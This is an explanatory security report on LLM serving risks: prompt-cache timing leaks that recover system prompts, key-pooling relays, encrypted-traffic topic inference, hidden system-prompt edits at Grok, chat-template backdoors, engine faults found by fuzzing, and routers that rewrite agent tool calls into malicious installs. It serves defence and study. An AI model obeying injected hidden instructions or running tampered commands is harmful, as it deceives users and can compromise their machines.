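The second reply suggests that someone who shares the cache sent the draft recently. The third makes a quiet server a less likely explanation. The attacker doesn't learn who sent the draft or what they asked about it. The attacker also gets only one clean attempt, because the test puts the draft into the cache.

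Recovering unknown text is much harder than testing a document the attacker already has. By default, vLLM uses blocks of 16 tokens, and a guess speeds up the reply only if the whole block is right. With a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens, Addagada puts the number of possible blocks at about 10^83. But business software often puts private details into a fixed template. An attacker who knows the template and lacks only an eight-digit account number has at most 100 million possibilities to test, and checking one suspected number can take a single request.

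### Early attacks and the 2024 audit

Song, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *The Early Bird Catches the Leak*, recovered hidden system prompts one token at a time. They tried possible next tokens, kept the one that produced a fast reply and moved on to the next position. Between guesses they flushed the cache with irrelevant requests so their own earlier guesses wouldn't mislead them. Their method distinguished cache hits from misses with 99% accuracy and recovered 89% of the text on average, using about 111 requests per token.

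*I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that doesn't need precise timing. Some engines can serve requests with the longest cached match first, so the attacker can recognize a correct guess because its reply arrives before those to the dummy requests. A third early attack, InputSnatch, worked on prompts with a known template. Addagada reports that it extracted diseases with 62% success but symptom descriptions with only 13.5%, presumably because there are fewer ways to name a disease than to describe symptoms.

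These attacks showed what shared caches could leak under good conditions. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 providers in September and October 2024 to find out whether commercial services shared caches between accounts. One account sent a long string of random letters. A second account then sent a string with the same opening, and the researchers compared its timings with those for new random strings. Nobody else would have sent those letters, so a consistent difference had to come from the first account's request.

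Researchers detected caching at eight providers. At seven of them, including OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure, at least one model shared its cache among all customers. At least five providers made changes after the researchers warned them.

Gu and colleagues could not use the leak to read prompts in practice, because they couldn't reliably detect one extra cached token over the internet. They also doubted that the attack by Song's team was a realistic threat, since it ran locally, without network delays, and used knowledge of what the prompts were likely to contain.

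### What providers now document

OpenAI now says it does not share caches between organisations. A company that serves many users through one OpenAI account can also give each user a separate cache key, which OpenAI says helps prevent "cache-hit probing".

Anthropic, too, promises in *Prompt caching* to keep organisations' caches separate. On its own API, it also separates workspaces, the divisions a customer can create within its account. Claude on Amazon Bedrock and the version Google manages separate only organisations. A bank that keeps two deal teams in different workspaces would therefore lose that protection if it moved to Bedrock.

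Google Cloud's *Prompt caching* says instead that each project has its own Claude cache. A project is smaller than an organisation, so the two descriptions conflict. Google's page lists older models and may be out of date, and relying on Anthropic's weaker promise would be safer.

OpenAI and Anthropic charge less for cached text, so they report how many tokens came from the cache. This lets users detect a cache hit without timing the response. On OpenAI's newer models, a match must reach a set boundary, such as the end of a message. That should make word-by-word guessing much harder, but it doesn't stop anyone from testing whether a complete document is cached.

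### Relays that merge their customers

Separating caches by account protects only customers the provider can tell apart. A relay may give each of its customers a separate key but forward all their requests with a single key of its own. Thousands of unrelated people then look like one organisation to OpenAI or Anthropic, and so share a cache.

Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *KeyPooling*, tested this with four requests from two accounts they controlled, Alice and Bob. With OpenAI's models, Alice first sent a long random text, and the provider reported 0 cached tokens. Bob then sent the same text, and the provider reported 1,408. Bob had never sent the text before, so those cached tokens must have come from Alice's request. Alice then repeated the text and also got 1,408, which shows that the cache was working. Finally, Bob sent an unrelated text and got 0, which shows that the provider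 wasn't reporting a match for everything.

Five open-source gateways, including LiteLLM, showed this pattern with both OpenAI and Anthropic when customers shared a provider key. None of them ties a customer to a particular provider key by default. Three choose a key separately for each request, so adding keys spreads each customer's text across more shared caches.

The researchers also examined 28 popular closed models on OpenRouter. They found leaks between accounts for 12, no leak on the route tested for one, and inconclusive results for 11, and did not test the other four. The 12 models carried 33.7% of the traffic to the 28 and 7.1% of OpenRouter's total. These percentages don't measure how many requests were exposed, because the team used one pair of accounts. On one route, the leak appeared in all five trials with OpenRouter's own provider keys and in none of the five trials where each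 customer supplied a separate key.

On another route, Sun and colleagues recovered an eight-word secret without access to the account that had sent it. They knew the text before the secret and had only four possible words for each position, so there were 65,536 combinations, fewer than there are five-digit numbers. The recovery took 128 requests, and the full experiment, including checks, took 258. They calculate that the same procedure would take 98,370 requests with 2,048 possible words per position. Two live runs with eight options per position stopped early because the cache did not respond consistently.

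A large relay can't always fix the problem by getting more accounts. Anthropic allows 100 workspaces per organisation, so a relay with 101 customers that relies on workspaces alone must put at least two customers in the same one. OpenAI's separate cache keys are a better option if the relay sets them itself. In tests of one gateway with an OpenAI model, a customer who copied another's key could read that customer's cache in all three trials. When the gateway computed the key from the customer's login and a secret, there were no leaks in three trials.

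### What it costs to separate customers

The cleanest defence is a separate cache for each customer. An engine can get the same effect by adding a secret salt for each customer to the first hash:

h_0 = H(customer's salt, tokens of the first block)

Every later label depends on the first, so the salt changes the whole chain.

Gu and colleagues thought that separate caches would keep much of the benefit, since different users rarely send the same long opening. That was reasonable in 2024, but coding agents have made it less true. Sun and colleagues collected 17 public openings, made up of instructions and tool definitions, from Claude Code, Cursor and OpenCode. All were longer than 1,024 tokens. In a simulation that put such openings before real conversations, fully separate caches cost 2.29 to 3.14 times as much as sharing everything.

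Most of that overhead is avoidable, because an engine can share the public opening of a prompt and add the salt at the first private block. Sun and colleagues estimate that this adds only 1.7% to 2.5% overhead compared with unrestricted sharing. Addagada makes a similar proposal and estimates that it keeps 93% of the time saved by caching when 2,000 of 2,119 tokens are public, and 63% when only 1,500 are. Neither estimate comes from a provider's live traffic, and both depend on someone correctly marking where the private text begins.

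*Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) proposes keeping new cache blocks private until a software detector classifies them as harmless. The detector can miss a trade secret that contains no name or number, and even harmless text can reveal something private. For example, if an assistant fetches a public page about bankruptcy before answering a question, a cache match on that page suggests that someone has asked about bankruptcy.

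### Why hiding a cache hit doesn't work

A provider that prefers to keep one shared cache could delay fast replies so that they look slow, a possible defence suggested by Gu and colleagues. Customers would lose the speed, but the provider would still save computing time.

In *Where the Savings Go*, Sun and Xiao (2026) showed in November that requests queued behind a cache match finish sooner, even if the matching request's response is delayed to hide the time saved. This happens because inference engines process waiting requests in order and don't sit idle while work remains. On an idle vLLM engine, a match of 1,024 tokens made all 16 requests behind it finish 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier.

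An attacker can therefore test a request without looking at its reply, by sending small requests just before and just after it and watching which of them finish together. Because the engine works in steps, this reveals how many steps the tested request took up.

Sun and Xiao score the attack by how often it reports a match when the text is in the cache, minus how often it reports one when it isn't. Perfect detection scores 1 and guessing scores 0. They replayed recorded traffic on a test engine at up to half its capacity, and the attack scored at least 0.98 with a single attempt for texts of 256 tokens or more.

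Random delays help only if they are very long. Addagada's simulation suggested that variations of about 20 milliseconds would stop one earlier attack. Sun and Xiao's attack still scored about 0.99 against that much noise when the match was 1,024 tokens or longer. To lower the score to 0.1, they had to delay each reply by an average of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds, depending on the match and how they arranged the requests. Few customers would accept several extra seconds on every reply, especially since the cache is meant to save time.

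They also proved a general limit. Any benefit that a customer can notice from other people's cached text is itself information about that text. If k other accounts send or hold a text and the provider allows a leak of at most ε on the same scale, then

average benefit to a customer ≤ R × k × ε

where R is the range over which the benefit can vary. With a range of one second, five other accounts and a permitted leak of 0.01, sharing can speed up replies by at most 50 milliseconds on average. If the permitted leak is zero, customers gain nothing and only the provider saves. The limit is looser for text that many accounts send, which is a further reason to share public openings and keep everything else separate.

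The proof covers customers who stay within ordinary rate limits. In principle, a provider could still hide matches perfectly on a single engine by scheduling all work as though no customer's text had matched another's. It would have to slow down some steps even when no match occurred, because it can't know exactly how long the skipped work would have taken.

The attack has practical limits. Sun and Xiao did not test it on a commercial service. Their score fell when engines were busy or when requests went to several machines without regard to what each had cached. The method can test whether a known text is in the cache, but it can't recover an unknown one.

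### What encrypted traffic reveals

Someone who can watch a customer's internet connection can also learn about a conversation, even if no customers share a cache. Encryption hides the words but not the size and timing of each piece of data. Chatbots usually send an answer a few tokens at a time, so the sizes can reveal roughly how long each word is. Gu and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which researchers partly reconstructed encrypted answers this way.

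In November 2025, Microsoft researchers described Whisper Leak, an attack that tries to identify the topic of a conversation rather than its words. They trained software to recognise the traffic patterns of questions about one subject, such as money laundering, and tested it on 28 models. For many models, they estimated that every conversation the software flagged would be about the chosen subject, even if only one conversation in 10,000 was, but that it would miss most of the relevant conversations. That may be good enough for a government looking for people to investigate, and governments and internet providers are well placed to watch the traffic.

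OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI introduced defences. OpenAI and Microsoft add random text of varying length to each piece of a streamed answer, so that its size reveals less. The researchers tested padding, sending tokens in groups and adding fake data. Each weakened the attack, but none stopped it completely. A customer can also turn off streaming and wait for the whole answer, which removes most of the pattern.

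### How practical are these attacks?

A break-in is far more effective for stealing whole conversations. The thieves Dragos caught in October 2026 copied complete requests, including passwords, without guessing. At the rate Song's team achieved, recovering a 10,000-token coding session would take more than a million requests, and the text would probably leave the cache long before the attacker finished. Anthropic, by default, keeps cached text for five minutes after its last use.

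Checking for a particular document is much more practical. One attempt with Sun and Xiao's method takes at most 176 requests and about 22,000 tokens, which would cost around two cents at $1 per million tokens. A company could use it to learn that a rival is using its stolen system prompt, or a litigant could learn that somebody is analysing a leaked memo. However, the attacker needs a good reason to suspect that the document is in the cache. If one candidate in 100 is there, Sun and Xiao calculate that a positive result is right at least 62% of the time. If only one in 1,000 is, that minimum falls to 14%.

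In the cache experiments on commercial services, the researchers used their own accounts as the victims, so the experiments don't show that criminals use the method. This is less reassuring than it would be for stolen keys, because cache attacks are harder to notice. A thief who uses a stolen key runs up a bill or leaves a login record, while an attacker who tests a cache sends ordinary requests from an ordinary account and pays for them.

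Companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic have caches separate from those of other organisations. The risk is greater for customers of relays and for organisations that run one engine for several groups who shouldn't see each other's work. Relay customers can supply their own provider keys where the relay allows it, and organisations that share an engine between groups can turn on vLLM's cache salt. For most of them, patching an exposed gateway or replacing a leaked key is more urgent than separating caches.

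## Can a compromised serving system change what a model says or does?

An attacker who controls part of a serving system can change a model's answers without retraining it. The weights determine only how the model turns a sequence of tokens into probabilities for the next token. Other software controls which tokens the model reads, which of the likely tokens it produces, and what text reaches the customer.

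### Six ways to change an answer

Leaving aside a provider that substitutes a cheaper model, an answer can change at six points:

| What changes | Who could change it | What the user would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions, such as the system prompt | The app's maker, the provider's staff, or a gateway or router | Usually nothing, unless the instruction is clumsy |
| Chat template, which formats the conversation for the model | Whoever packaged the model file, or anyone who can edit it on the server | Nothing in the conversation itself |
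| Weights in memory | Someone who controls the engine or its machine | Anything from gibberish to a rare wrong answer |
| Cached state | An intruder in the engine, or another customer whose request sets off a bug | A fluent wrong answer, or one that rambles |
| Sampling settings | The provider, or a router that edits the request | Stray words, or slightly worse answers |
| Response in transit | Any gateway, router or reseller on the route | A normal-looking answer or command |

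Changing the weights in memory takes the most access. An intruder who controls the engine could overwrite some of the weights, or load a second set trained to misbehave when a chosen phrase appears in the prompt. The file on disk could stay the same, so checking it would find nothing wrong, and restarting the engine would remove both the change and the evidence of it. But the edits would take preparation, because careless ones would probably ruin the model's answers in general. An intruder with that much control can get much the same result more easily by adding a sentence to the prompt.

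### Instructions that users never see

In May 2025, one added instruction led Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to explain "white genocide" in South Africa to users who had asked about other subjects. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes a user who got such a reply after asking Grok to confirm a baseball player's salary. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) reports a similar reply to a question about another player's statistics. The replies stopped within a few hours, and many were deleted.

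xAI's statement, quoted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of Grok's bot on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. The change told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, whoever made it got around the company's review process. It was the second such case that year. In February, by a co-founder's account, an employee had pushed an unapproved change that made Grok briefly censor sources saying that Musk and President Trump spread misinformation.

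The public has only xAI's word that nobody approved the May change, and the company didn't name the person responsible. Whether or not anyone approved it, one edit reached everyone who used the bot. People noticed because the answers had nothing to do with the questions. An instruction to favour one company's products in recommendations could have gone unnoticed for much longer.

However, instructions control a model imprecisely. In July 2025 Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler", and xAI removed another directive from its prompt. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, said in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that language models don't precisely understand their system prompts. An attacker's hidden instruction likewise changes what a model tends to write, so an attacker who needs the reply to contain an exact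 command would do better to edit it directly.

After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompt, according to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*. Publishing it lets outsiders read the instructions xAI intends to use, but not necessarily all the text the model receives, because other software can add to the prompt later.

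An attacker can change what a model says or does by editing its chat template, a short program that joins the system prompt and the conversation into a single text and marks where each speaker begins. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) explains that in GGUF, a common file format for open-weight models, the template is stored in the same file as the weights. The serving engine loads the template automatically, and anyone with the file can change it using ordinary editing tools.

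*BadTemplate* (2026) shows how an attacker could use this. The altered template adds the attacker's instructions to the system prompt each time it formats a conversation, and the model follows them with no retraining. The operator's own copy of the system prompt stays unchanged. Because the template is a program, it could also add the text only when a prompt mentions a certain topic, such as a particular bank. An operator who downloads a model from an unofficial source therefore needs to check the template as well as the weights. *BadTemplate* proposes using another language model to check templates for hidden instructions.

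### How sampling faults reached Claude's users

Once a model has computed the probabilities for the next token, the engine chooses one according to its sampling settings. Suppose a sentence in a medical summary begins "The patient should", and the model gives "not" a probability of 90%, "also" 6% and "then" 4%. If the engine wrongly drops the most probable token, "also" comes out 60% of the time and reverses the sentence's meaning, even though the model worked correctly.

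Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes a sampling fault of this kind and two other faults from that year. A shortcut for finding the most probable tokens on Google's TPU chips sometimes returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes. A workaround from December 2024 had accidentally hidden the problem until late August 2025, when engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. After that, the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

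In the second fault, a wrong setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that didn't belong. Some people who asked questions in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the answer, and some got obvious syntax errors in code.

The third fault lasted longest. From August 5, the system sent about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer prompts, which gave worse answers. A routine change on August 29 made this more common, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Some users were affected much more than others, because later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server.

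Anthropic began deploying a fix on September 4, a month after the fault appeared. Its tests had missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Each fault also had different symptoms on different machines, so users' complaints seemed to contradict one another. Privacy rules further slowed the investigation by limiting which conversations engineers could read. Customers who choose zero data retention (ZDR) would presumably face the same difficulty, since answers that weren't kept can't be checked later.

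These faults involved no attacker, and the company was under no pressure to hide anything, but they give a rough idea of how long altered answers can go unnoticed at a large developer. For more than three weeks, about one Sonnet 4 request in 125 went to the wrong servers before the problem grew. An attacker interested in one customer or one topic could alter a far smaller share of answers.

### When one customer's request disturbs another's

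People with no special access can attack the engine through its shared memory. Zhao and colleagues built GRIEF, a program that searches for faults that appear only when several valid requests overlap. It sends requests in a timed sequence, whereas ordinary tests send one at a time and check the answer. For example, GRIEF might send one request, send a second five milliseconds later, and cancel the first while the second is still running.

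It then varies the sequence by shifting the timings, adding or removing events, and splicing two sequences together. It keeps the sequences that cause odd delays, strange outputs or suspicious reuse of cached blocks, and varies them further. Because the prompts are the same in every run, a changed answer suggests that the engine caused the change.

Zhao and colleagues ran GRIEF for eight hours on vLLM and eight on SGLang, using a small model with half a billion weights. They report 15 potential vulnerabilities, of which developers confirmed 10. Two have CVE numbers, which identify entries in a public catalogue of software flaws. The paper's own breakdown covers only 13 of the 15:

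| Type of fault | vLLM | SGLang | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted or badly separated state | 5 | 2 | 7 of 7 |
| Severe slowdown | 2 | 2 | 2 of 4 |
| Crash or hang | 1 | 1 | 1 of 2 |

A changed answer doesn't prove that anything went wrong. Chips round their arithmetic slightly differently depending on what else is in the batch, and when two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can decide between them. GRIEF therefore replays each suspicious sequence under controlled conditions, with the engine always choosing the most probable token. If the answer differs from the original, GRIEF finds the first token where they part and calculates

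Δ = log P(replay token) − log P(original token)

where both probabilities come from the replay. It dismisses the case if the original token is among the N most probable and Δ is below a small tolerance, ε. Otherwise it reports a fault. With invented probabilities, N = 5 and ε = 0.1, two cases might look like this:

| Original token | Replay token | Δ | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "big" (40%) | "large" (41%) | 0.02 | Near-tie, dismissed |
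| "63" (0.05%) | "87" (98%) | 7.6 | Real fault |

In the second case, the model running normally would almost never have written "63", so something other than rounding probably caused it. The rule will miss real faults that only change which of two likely words the model picks, but it keeps developers from investigating harmless ones.

### Did one user's data enter another's answer?

To see what users would notice, Zhao and colleagues gave a larger model school arithmetic problems while a second request triggered one of the vLLM faults. In one problem, a mother receives 24 baby outfits, then twice as many, then 15 more. The model correctly answered 87 when it processed the problem alone. When the triggering request ran at the same time, the model left out the first 24 and answered 63 in all ten trials, still in fluent prose. An ordinary second request did not change the answer this way.

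Their explanation is stale cached state. When a request ends, the engine reassigns its memory blocks to another request. If the engine doesn't properly clear or overwrite a block, the model can read the leftover numbers as if they were part of the new customer's text. One person's data could then influence another's answer without either seeing the other's words.

The researchers also tried three unrelated texts as the trigger, and each corrupted answer stayed exactly the same. An attacker using this fault therefore couldn't control what the wrong answer said, and there was no sign of readable text crossing from one request to another. VulDB's *Submit #801297* (2026), the original report of the flaw, claims that one user's data could appear word for word in another's response, but this experiment didn't show that.

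Even the weaker claim is in doubt. GCVE's *CVE-2026-7141* (2026) lists the flaw as disputed because ordinary batching and rounding could explain the different answers. It also notes that the proposed patch didn't fix the problem. OSV's *CVE-2026-7141* (2026) still marked the flaw as disputed in late October, with a severity of 2.9 out of 10.

Some of the evidence fits the sceptical explanation fairly well. Rounding depends on the size and shape of a batch, not on what the words in it mean, so it too could give the same wrong answer whatever the trigger text. In the baby-outfit example, the two answers first differ at a harmless choice between "24 times 2" and "24 multiplied by 2", some way before the arithmetic goes wrong. If those two words were almost equally likely, GRIEF's own rule would have excluded the case. In another example, the model found the right answer but kept rechecking it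 until it reached its length limit, and it was marked wrong because the scoring program took the last number as the answer.

On the other hand, developers confirmed all seven faults of this type, and running an ordinary request alongside did not change the answers, which suggests that rounding was not the cause. vLLM has a setting that makes results independent of the batch. Repeating the experiment with it turned on should help settle the question, because the differences should disappear if rounding caused them.

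A separate flaw in vLLM is a clearer example of answers crossing between customers. The engine calculates where each piece of data in a batch sits in memory. If the calculated number is too large for the space reserved for it, it wraps round to a small one, like a car's odometer returning to zero, and the engine reads from the wrong place. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-73558* (2026), a customer could then receive part or all of another customer's result from the same batch. vLLM fixed the flaw in version 0.27.0, and nobody has marked it as disputed. The official score rates it only as a leak, with no effect on integrity, even though a customer who receives someone else's result also gets a wrong answer.

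### A slowdown of 1,361 times

GRIEF also found that one customer can almost stop the service for everybody else on the machine. In the test, eight ordinary clients first completed 3,618 requests, with a median time to first token of 12.1 milliseconds. A ninth client then repeatedly sent the same valid type of request, one at a time, for 47 minutes. During that time, only 16 ordinary requests got a first token, after a median of 18.8 seconds. Speeds returned to normal when the ninth client stopped.

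Zhao and colleagues report a 1,361-fold increase in delay. Their published medians give an increase of about 1,550-fold, and their figures for the slowest 1% of requests give about 1,150-fold, so the 1,361 presumably comes from some other average. The service was useless to the other eight clients, even though the server stayed up and reported no error.

The unusual requests created extra work for the processor that runs the engine's main loop, so the operating system kept pausing that loop. Every customer waited because the AI chip sat idle between steps, not because of an ordinary queue. Fair scheduling inside the engine doesn't help much, because the scheduler can't run while the loop is paused.

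Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-9540* (2026) describes a denial-of-service flaw in vLLM 0.19.0. It credits the person who reported the disputed flaw, and the two flaws may be the same. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-9540* lists three of the company's commercial AI products as affected.

All of GRIEF's experiments ran on the researchers' own servers. A commercial provider may limit unusual requests, restart a stalled engine or spread customers over many machines, so the results show what the software allows but not how often customers are affected.

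### Routers that rewrite commands

An attacker who wants a particular outcome can edit the model's answer on its way back, which is easier than exploiting an engine bug. In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu and colleagues tested 28 paid and 400 free routers to see whether any did this. Crosley (2026) describes the method in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*. The researchers connected a coding agent in an isolated environment to each router, gave it realistic tasks, ran every command that came back, and watched for unexpected connections and file changes. They counted a router as malicious only if it had changed a tool call into an attacker-controlled command or software package.

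| What the router did | Paid (28) | Free (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Put malicious code into tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| Used a planted AWS key | 0 | 17 |
| Took cryptocurrency with a planted key | 0 | 1 |

The nine routers that altered commands make up about 2% of the sample. The paid group is too small to show whether paying makes customers safer. Most of the routers came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and the study left out enterprise services, so the 2% figure doesn't apply to routers in general.

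It may also be too low for the routers the team did test. Two of the nine concealed their attacks. One began its attacks only after 50 requests. The other attacked only agents that ran commands without asking their user, and only in projects written in the programming languages Rust or Go. A customer who tried either router with a few harmless questions would have concluded that it was safe, and other routers may have attacked only under conditions that the researchers never met.

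The change can be tiny. An agent might ask to install `requests`, a popular Python package, and the router might change the name to `reqeusts`, a package that the attacker has uploaded to the same public library. The command still has the right form and uses a trusted site. The malicious package can then remain on the machine for later sessions, even if the developer stops using the router.

Liu and colleagues also set up badly secured relays as decoys and found that other operators sent their customers' traffic through them. The decoys handled about two billion tokens and exposed 440 Codex sessions. In 401 of these (91%), the agent had permission to run commands without asking. The users had chosen a different service and could not see that their traffic also passed through a decoy. If a criminal had run the decoys, a simple altered command would probably have been enough to take over most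 of the machines running these sessions.

Laboratory tests suggest that agents won't notice altered tool calls. The team sent such calls to four coding agents, including Codex and Claude Code, and almost all were in a form the agent accepted. A permission prompt or a sandbox could still have stopped some of them from running. Xie and colleagues separately reproduced the same types of attack against an ordinary router.

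A company can reduce the danger by blocking commands that download from unapproved sites or install unapproved packages. According to Crosley, such a filter stopped every simple attack in the team's artificial tests and wrongly blocked 1% of harmless commands. But attackers who knew about the filter got past it every time, for example by putting their code on an approved site.

### How much of this has attackers behind it?

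Only the router and Grok cases provide evidence that people deliberately changed answers in services open to the public, and neither required breaking into an inference engine. The router operators rewrote commands, presumably for gain. Whoever changed Grok's prompt already had access to it and wanted to spread a political message.

The template attack and the disputed cache fault come from laboratory research, and Anthropic's faults were accidents. In the break-ins that Microsoft and Dragos investigated, the intruders stole keys, copied prompts and mined cryptocurrency, and neither company reported altered answers. Attackers may find theft more profitable, but altered answers are also less likely to leave evidence. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier research in which more than 35% of inference-engine bugs had symptoms other than a crash, so even operators who watch their servers closely may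 get no alert.

For now, companies should assume that some cheap or free routers already alter commands. Tampering inside a large provider's engines is also plausible, but the evidence that anyone has tried it is much weaker.

### Why a wrong answer can do more harm than no answer

Customers know something is wrong during an outage, and they can wait or use something else. Suppose a service answers a million requests a day. A four-hour outage would stop about 167,000 of them. A fault that altered 0.8% of answers for 30 days would affect 240,000, and nobody would know which ones. To be certain of finding them all, customers would have to recheck 30 million answers, many of which would already be in reports, medical notes or software.

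Many of the altered answers would do no damage. Language models already make mistakes, and an organisation that checks their work will catch some deliberate errors too. For some services, an outage is clearly worse than an altered answer. An ambulance dispatcher who gets no answer for ten minutes may be in more trouble than one who gets a slightly odd summary but can still hear the caller.

Agents make silent alteration much more dangerous because they remove the person who might have caught it. A person who reads a strange command in a chat window can decide not to run it, but an agent with permission to act may run it within a second. The command can copy passwords or install a program that remains after the operator repairs the serving system. The false reply also stays in the conversation, so even an unaltered model may later build on it.

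An organisation that suspects its model's answers have changed may have to switch the service off until it knows which answers it can trust. If a hospital learned that some of the past month's summaries were wrong, for example, it would have to work without the tool while staff rechecked the old records.

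## What happens when an AI service stops?

A hospital can plan for the interruption when it switches off its model to check for altered answers, but most outages come without warning. The cause of an outage largely determines how long it lasts and whether a second provider would help.

### Why services stop

Two studies of large providers suggest that ordinary technical faults cause much of the disruption to AI services. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), which covers Microsoft, found that most incidents in its language-model services began with infrastructure. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorts 156 serious incidents into failures of infrastructure, model configuration, the inference engine and operations. Both studies describe incidents from the provider's perspective, but a customer choosing a backup also has to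 consider attacks, physical damage and legal orders. The recovery times below are rough estimates.

| Cause | What happens | Typical recovery | Would a second provider help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty update | New software or a wrong setting crashes servers or misdirects requests | Minutes to hours | Yes, unless it runs the same faulty software |
| Overload | Requests arrive faster than the chips can answer them | Minutes to hours | Yes, if it has spare chips |
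| Failure of a shared supplier | A cloud, network or power company fails | Hours | Only if it uses another supplier |
| Denial-of-service attack | An attacker crowds out customers with traffic or costly requests | Hours, sometimes repeatedly | Yes, unless the attacker targets both |
| Physical damage | Fire, flood or weapons destroy machines | Weeks or months for the site | Only if its machines are elsewhere |
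| Withdrawal | The provider ends the service, or a government forbids it | Weeks, or never | Usually, if the order covers one company |

These causes can be hard to tell apart from outside. A provider that loses a tenth of its machines at the busiest hour will look overloaded, and the overload gets worse if customers' software keeps resending failed requests. A denial-of-service attack can look the same, and the slowdown found by GRIEF showed that such an attack doesn't need much traffic.

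Providers sometimes explain an outage afterwards. On March 26 and 27, 2026, a network fault disrupted communication between parts of Anthropic's serving system, and two Claude models returned errors for nearly ten hours. According to *Elevated error rates on Opus 4.6* (2026), a copy of the company's account, Anthropic ended the problem by moving the work to healthy machines, so the repair depended on having spare ones.

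### How reliable the main services were in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic publish their availability over rolling periods of about 90 days. A service with 99% availability is down for nearly 22 hours in 90 days. The table combines status-page figures from OpenAI (2026) and Anthropic (2026) with figures from Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) and Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime*. The hours in brackets are approximate downtime.

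| Period | ChatGPT | OpenAI APIs | claude.ai | Claude API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 to March 2026 | 99.91% (2) | 99.99% (0.2) | – | – |
| 90 days to late April | – | – | – | 99.05% (20) |
| 90 days to June 10 | – | – | 98.82% (25) | 99.17% (18) |
| 90 days to early September | 99.64% (8) | 99.94% (1) | 99.40% (13) | 99.50% (11) |

Claude became more reliable over the summer but was still less reliable than OpenAI's services, especially for software that calls the models directly. Uptime Institute, which studies data-centre reliability, called the April figure substandard for business services.

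These figures are averages across models and types of customer, so a company that relies on one busy model may have much lower availability in a quarter than the table shows. Some customers get higher availability. In the 90 days to August 26, Anthropic reported 100% for Claude for Government, compared with 99.36% for claude.ai.

Availability figures also depend heavily on the counting method. Pulsetic's *ChatGPT vs. Claude* counts a service as available only when its status page shows no open incident, however minor. By that measure, ChatGPT was available 73.4% of the time over 90 days and Claude 79.9%, which reverses the official ranking. OpenAI had logged 105 incidents and Anthropic 47, but many affected only one feature or a small share of requests, so these percentages are a poor indication of how often a typical request failed.

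Most incidents are short. The median ChatGPT incident lasted 1 hour 47 minutes, and Pulsetic's *Claude vs. ChatGPT* puts the median for Claude at 1 hour 14 minutes. But longer ones can last most of a working day. On March 3, errors on Claude Opus 4.6 came and went for 7.5 hours because early fixes didn't last, according to IsDown's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.6* (2026). IsAIDownNow's *ChatGPT problems on 25 November 2026* (2026) records a disruption of 4 hours 24 minutes for some ChatGPT users.

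### Three services fail on one morning

On September 3, 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed within a few hours of each other. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) gives the companies' explanations. The times below are in UTC and come from Xinhua, Notebookcheck and the incident records that Ticong compares in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* (2026).

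| Service | Began | Ended | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, including its API and Claude Code | 13:26 | 16:16 | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok, including its US APIs | 13:30 | 17:07 | An outage at a computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 14:43 | Fix at 15:17, further errors later, closed by 16:55 | A routing error |

Some users also complained about Google's Gemini, but CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* found no confirmation from Google.

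A connection between Claude's failure and Grok's is plausible. They began within minutes of each other, and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, apologised to its "impacted compute partners". Anthropic, one of SpaceXAI's partners, had agreed to rent all the capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre that is also in Memphis, according to ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on*. IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) says that Claude's users received "Overloaded" errors, which would fit a sudden loss of machines. However, Anthropic has not named the supplier involved, and it also rents capacity from several other companies.

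The evidence connecting ChatGPT's outage to the other two is weaker. OpenAI blamed a routing error and hasn't said that extra traffic caused it. Some people on X suggested that users leaving Claude and Grok had overloaded ChatGPT, and a surge could expose a weakness in how OpenAI directs requests. Outage reports on the website Downdetector peaked at over 35,000 for ChatGPT in the United States, about 1,400 for Claude and 1,200 for Grok. If reports are even a rough guide to the number of users, Claude and Grok had too few to overwhelm ChatGPT, although heavy users of coding agents could generate more traffic than the same number of ordinary users.

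A popular theory was that Microsoft's Azure cloud caused the failures. Notebookcheck found no matching incident in Azure's official history, so the theory rests mainly on the timing. None of the three companies attributed its failure to an attack.

Ticong calculates that all three services were affected at once for 93 minutes, from the start of OpenAI's routing error to the end of Claude's incident. OpenAI applied its fix after 34 minutes, so many ChatGPT users may have regained service well before the 93 minutes were over.

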